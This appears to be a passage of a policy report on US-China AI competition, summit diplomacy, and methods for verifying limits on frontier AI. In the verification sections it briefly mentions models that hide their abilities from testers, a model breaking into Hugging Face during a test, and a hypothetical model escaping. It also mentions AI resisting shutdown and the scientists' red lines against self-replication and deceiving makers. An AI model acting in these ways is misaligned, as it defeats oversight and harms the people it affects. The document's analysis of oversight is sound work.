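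Anthropic had given Chinese commentators earlier reasons for suspicion. In a May policy paper, it argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Analysts at Fudan University read another Anthropic report more closely and accurately described its idea of a pause as a joint step that would need both China and the United States, along with effective verification. They also saw it as part of a safety "narrative" the company had been building for years.

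These articles come mostly from state media, which choose whom to quote, so they may make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is. The criticism also came from outside China. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

Amodei wrote that he wanted to contain China's AI development, so the Chinese critics were right about that. They had less evidence that safety was only a pretext. Amodei's essay had committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, and the company later put off training a model. A company seeking only an advantage over China had little reason to do either.

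American suspicion also had grounds other than misunderstanding. A few days before the September essay, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, a practice called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If the accusation is true, better communication would not remove the part of the conflict that comes from what Chinese companies did.

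### How far apart the two countries are

Chinese models are months behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in hacking at six to seven months.

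Stanford's 2026 AI Index, however, found a difference of only 2.7 percent in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models. Models with similar test scores can still differ greatly in ability, especially when both score near the top of the scale. These estimates also cover only released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, published by The Decoder, reports that an analysis Anthropic cited in May put Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The article also lists reasons Chinese laboratories stay close anyway, including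 smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through data centers in other countries.

A three-month lead allows only about three months of extra caution. If American developers stopped completely while Chinese developers continued, China would catch up in three months. If the Americans worked at half speed, China would take six months to catch up, but the Americans would make three months of progress in that time, so they would still gain only three months for safety work. A seven-month lead would allow seven. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

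Amodei hopes pacing will give researchers "an extra year or two". A US lead of a few months can't provide that, so either China has to slow down too or the United States has to widen its lead first. He wants to try both, but Chinese critics cite the chip controls meant to widen the lead as proof that the offer to cooperate is insincere.

China has reasons both to accept and to refuse a joint pause in AI training. A pause would leave it only months behind the United States, which may be better than its position later if its share of computing power keeps shrinking. But the United States could still run about nine times as much AI during the pause, so Beijing might see the deal as making American superiority permanent.

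Being close to the frontier may also have made Chinese leaders more concerned about safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum in July 2026 that they treated foundation model safety as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention to it as those models caught up. Lu was unsure whether the change was sincere or would lead to action. If this pattern is real, keeping China far behind could make its leaders less attentive to the dangers that Americans want them to take seriously.

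### Whether a lead makes restraint affordable

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments are giving up safety for an advantage they won't keep. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country protects itself better by moving faster, even by a month, than by reducing risk through oversight. He argues that when each government drops its rules for fear of the others, all of them become less safe.

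Abiri examines three assumptions behind this view:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in 13 months.
- **Rules slow innovation.** Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- **Speed makes a country safer.** Abiri argues that weaker rules increase the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation now, from biological weapons later, and eventually from AGI that nobody can control.

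The first reply is valid but limited, and the gap has not kept shrinking. Stanford's 2026 figure of 2.7 percent is no smaller than the one Abiri took from the previous year's index. A lead that disappears quickly is also a reason to fear slowing down alone.

The comparison with environmental standards works for rules on testing and disclosure, which needn't delay a company much. Astral Codex Ten puts the likely cost of the main safety demands at 1 to 2 percent, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. The comparison works badly for limits on pace, because they are meant to slow companies down.

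Amodei and Chhabra take the opposing view that pressure on China makes restraint possible. They argue that if chip controls keep China well behind, American companies can take more care, and Beijing may have more reason to negotiate.

Parrack thinks the United States can already slow its AI research without falling behind China. He would limit the computing power that laboratories use for research while letting them keep selling and using AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The laboratory could therefore match Chinese progress with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release.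 Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise suddenly eliminate the American lead.

Some of Parrack's figures need care. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. But American companies compete with one another, and if four of them each used half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still an enormous advantage. Parrack also considers that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't, and that export controls might fail. Either would weaken his case.

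The two sides disagree more about how China responds to pressure than about whether safety rules are feasible. The writer Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma and making an arms race more likely.

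Neither critic shows that a friendlier American policy would make China slow down, and China's refusal of the H20 chip is a reason to doubt that it would. Parrack's plan carries less risk of provoking China than Amodei's, because it uses the advantage the United States already has to allow for caution and does not require Washington to widen it.

### Countries that depend on both

Most countries have no frontier developer and can't make advanced chips, so they depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Around June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The order gives some support to British officials' fear that Britain could lose access to American models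 if it passed an independent safety law.

China presents itself as the alternative. Its open models are cheap, and a user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer describes this as an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She thinks developing countries may like the offer because they can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would respect other countries' independence when it conflicted with Chinese politics. Taiwan is building its own language model to avoid relying on Chinese ones.

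Taiwan has the most to lose from a spiral of suspicion, since its factories make the most advanced chips. Triolo warns in The Cairo Review that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise consider. This is speculation, but it shows how a false belief about a rival's progress could endanger a third country.

Smaller states have little power to slow AI development in the United States or China, but they could help the two countries check on each other. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on democratic governments. It proposes a UN process on verifying limits on frontier AI, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Those states could press for inspections without appearing to want the lead in AI themselves,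 though the United States and China would still have to admit inspectors.

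## What talks between Washington and Beijing have produced

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. According to the United States, they have also agreed to involve people in major military decisions. As of early December 2026, neither has publicly promised to slow AI development or to let the other inspect its laboratories or data centers.

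### What each government announced

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials called the meeting "candid and constructive" and Chinese officials were similarly polite, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but that round did not take place. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks "modest".

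The main result came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that wording. It does not cover AI that detects an apparent attack or recommends a response, so a person who trusts a false warning from such a system could still start a war.

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this happened mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials had run the talks without involving agencies that both understood frontier models and had authority over them. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026.

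| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | No published way to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No matching statement in the following weeks | A new government dialogue on AI | First session in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No published rules for the channel |
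| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for human control of AI; no mention of a military agreement | No published explanation of how it would work |

The White House said that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The official Chinese list of outcomes, published by the state broadcaster CCTV, kept the ordinary Chinese word for AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept the ordinary English one. The new name covers all AI, so it isn't evidence that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

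The two governments also described the dialogue's purpose slightly differently. According to the American fact sheet, it is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. The day after it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also made a narrower claim, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a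 general had ordered the operation.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Beijing may have agreed in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

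A promise of human involvement may change little, even if both sides mean it, because a person can be involved without having time to check much. The American planners who used the Maven system against Iran averaged one target every 86 seconds or less.

### What the two sides have carried out

American and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, shortly before the Washington summit, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations. Asia Society warns that the Treasury has little experience of AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will have trouble coordinating the many agencies that want to take part.

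Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more useful than another statement of principle, but Bessent did not list it among the results afterward.

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'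 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentioned a signing in its report on the Shenzhen meeting.

### What Xi and Trump wanted

Xi said at the White House on September 24 that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

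According to Xinhua's Chinese readout of that day's talks, Xi said the two countries should play to their strengths "rather than guard against each other". Beijing has long complained about American chip controls, so this was probably a request to loosen them. Instead, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

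The leaders also disagree about who should write the rules. China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But Washington did ask for the alert system and for talks on testing, so it hasn't refused to discuss the dangers.

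Neither Xi nor Trump has publicly offered to limit his own country's most advanced AI. Xi has called for human control without saying what a Chinese developer would have to stop doing, and Trump has said he doesn't want limits.

Xi's remarks probably reflect both diplomacy and concern. They make China look responsible beside an American president who rejects regulation, and a leader indifferent to AI danger could have made all of them to seek looser chip controls and more influence at the UN. China's safety framework, which describes AI resisting shutdown, is better evidence of concern. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had also asked the Americans whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A government that thought the danger imaginary would have less reason to ask, though the question is also a convenient way to criticize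 a rival.

### The case that Beijing would not keep its word

The closest precedent is a September 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Obama's administration had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

It is unclear whether the pledge reduced Chinese hacking. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State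 Security, an accusation Beijing denied.

The pledge had no inspectors and no agreed way to settle accusations. It also depended on intent, because it ruled out spying for a company's profit but not for national security. An AI agreement with the same weaknesses would probably break down too. The dispute over whether Chinese developers improperly copied American models already looks similar.

Other cases support the sceptics. Xi said in 2015 that China had "no intention to militarize" the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it later installed missiles. Under a 2020 trade deal, China bought less than 60 percent of the American goods and services it had promised to buy over two years, though the pandemic was partly to blame.

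Beijing has also cut off the kind of contact it has now agreed to set up for AI. It canceled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, which is when Beijing has been least willing to talk.

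### Agreements that lasted, and American withdrawals

China has a better record where cheating is easy to detect. It agreed under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to end production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists found that worldwide emissions were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from South Korea and Japan that they could collect without Beijing's permission. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back.

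In 2019, China kept a promise to control all drugs related to fentanyl as a class. Direct shipments of fentanyl to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers switched to selling the ingredients, which the promise did not cover. Similarly, an AI agreement that covered only the training of large models might push developers toward other ways of improving AI.

The two countries can also keep a dialogue going for decades. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Beijing interrupted the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but they resumed in 2024. That record is more encouraging for a dialogue on testing methods, which can survive a two-year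 gap, than for a hotline, which has to be available at all times.

Chinese officials have reasons to doubt Washington too. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. China was a party to that deal. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice, and it left a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Geneva talks on AI lasted for one meeting.

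Leaving an agreement openly is different from cheating in secret, because the other side knows the agreement has ended. But a Chinese official who asked Xi to hold back a valuable model under an agreement would still have to explain why the next American president would keep to it. A sensible agreement would therefore have each side take small steps in turn, so that neither loses much if the other leaves.

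### How each side could check the other

An agreement to slow down would need checks that detect cheating quickly. If the leading American models are about three months ahead, an annual inspection could come long after a cheater has caught up.

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Enough computing power for forbidden training | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what known chips are doing | Companies have sales records, but the two countries share no register |
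| Inspecting data centers | Large training runs at declared sites | Small hidden sites, and training disguised as ordinary use | Researchers have designs, but no agreement provides for inspections |
| Outside testing of models | Dangerous abilities in models that developers hand over | Secret models, and models that hide what they can do | Both countries test models, mostly voluntarily and separately |
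| Incident reports | Accidents that a developer notices and admits | Accidents that it overlooks or conceals | The two governments have agreed on a channel but published no rules |

**Counting chips** could work because frontier models need tens of thousands of advanced chips and only a few companies can make those chips. But the count would start with large gaps. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Americans never handle Huawei's own chips, so counting those would require access to Chinese factories.

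A chip can also help prove where it is by exchanging signals with servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it can be. Beijing would be wary of this if the technology were American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after members of Congress had proposed location tracking. Engineers from both countries would probably have to examine the design before either government trusted it.

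Inspecting data centers would show what the chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then compare snapshots from a small random sample of chips with the developer's own records. If 1 percent of the chips at a site were doing forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

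Sampling can't find a data center that nobody declared. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, and satellites would probably spot its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 1,000 chips needs only one or two megawatts, about as much as a large office building. A government could spread forbidden work over many such sites, though the work would be slower and more people would have to keep it secret. Inspectors also have to tell training from ordinary use. That is getting harder because developers now improve models partly by having them practice tasks, which can look much like serving customers.

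Outside testing is technically the most ready method. The US Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but the arrangement is voluntary and focuses on hacking.

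Neither government is well organized to test models jointly. The American center with the most testing expertise can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. China has several competing agencies and no single body with clear authority to judge frontier risks. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build a working system.

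Access is also unequal, because Americans can examine the weights of China's open models but Chinese testers can't examine those of closed American ones. Asia Society suggests starting with the dangers of biological and nuclear weapons, since neither country wants a third party to obtain them. Hacking is a harder subject because both governments do it.

**Incident reports** depend most on honesty. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du explain why reporting is difficult in an article for *The Diplomat*, republished by the University of Technology Sydney as *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the company that reports it bears the burden and may show attackers a weakness. They argue that Washington has an interest in such cooperation even if it neither trusts China nor slows down.

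If an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a call reporting it within hours might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack, but only if Chinese officials believed the caller. They would be more likely to believe the caller if earlier reports had proved accurate, which is a reason to use the channel for minor incidents first.

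These methods work better together. A chip count limits how much computing power a hidden site could have, and inspections show whether the declared chips are where they should be. None of them would reliably detect a better training method that needs few chips.

### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Scientists and former officials have kept talking when governments did not. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

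The most specific agreements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement proposing red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
- acting to gain undue power or influence;
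- substantially helping someone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- misleading its makers or regulators about its ability or tendency to do any of these.

At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. No government has adopted the list, and developers in both countries are now working toward AI that improves itself. The scientists can't bind anyone, but their list shows that experts from both countries can agree on what to forbid in more detail than the phrase "human control" provides. Negotiators could use it as a first draft.

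Chinese participants tend to recommend modest steps. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in *AI Safety in China* calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on testing, rehearsals for an AI accident, shared definitions and a channel for incidents. Two of these four proposals are now on the official agenda. Unofficial talks may have supplied them, although officials could easily have thought of them themselves. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

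Many Chinese participants work at institutions close to the state. They are therefore less independent, but their proposals are also more likely to reach officials and less likely to contradict policy.

### What would count as costly restraint

Neither government has yet given up anything valuable in these talks. Several acts would be much stronger evidence of concern, whichever government did them first:

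- ordering a leading developer to delay or withdraw a profitable model that failed a test for weapons knowledge or loss of control;
- letting the other side's inspectors count chips and examine training records at a large data center;
- capping the computing power of its largest training runs and allowing outsiders to check;
- reporting an embarrassing AI accident that the other side would not otherwise have discovered.

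The same act can be a bigger sacrifice for one country than for the other. China gains influence abroad from free open-weight models, so a rule against releasing dangerous ones would be a real sacrifice for Beijing. The United States gains most from its lead, so capping the largest training runs at the same level in both countries would set it back more than China. Washington could also offer to loosen a chip restriction in return for inspections. This would show that it is willing to give something up for a check on China, though it would not be restraint in developing AI.

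Some expensive policies don't show that a government takes AI danger seriously. American chip controls cost Nvidia sales, but they slow China's AI development, not America's. China's limits on imports of American chips slow its own developers, but Beijing's aim seems to be self-reliance, not safety. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is worth having, but it requires little sacrifice, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use them.

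The incident channel offers the easiest opportunity. If a government used it to admit that one of its country's models had escaped, it would reveal an embarrassing secret to its rival and perhaps give away how advanced its AI was.
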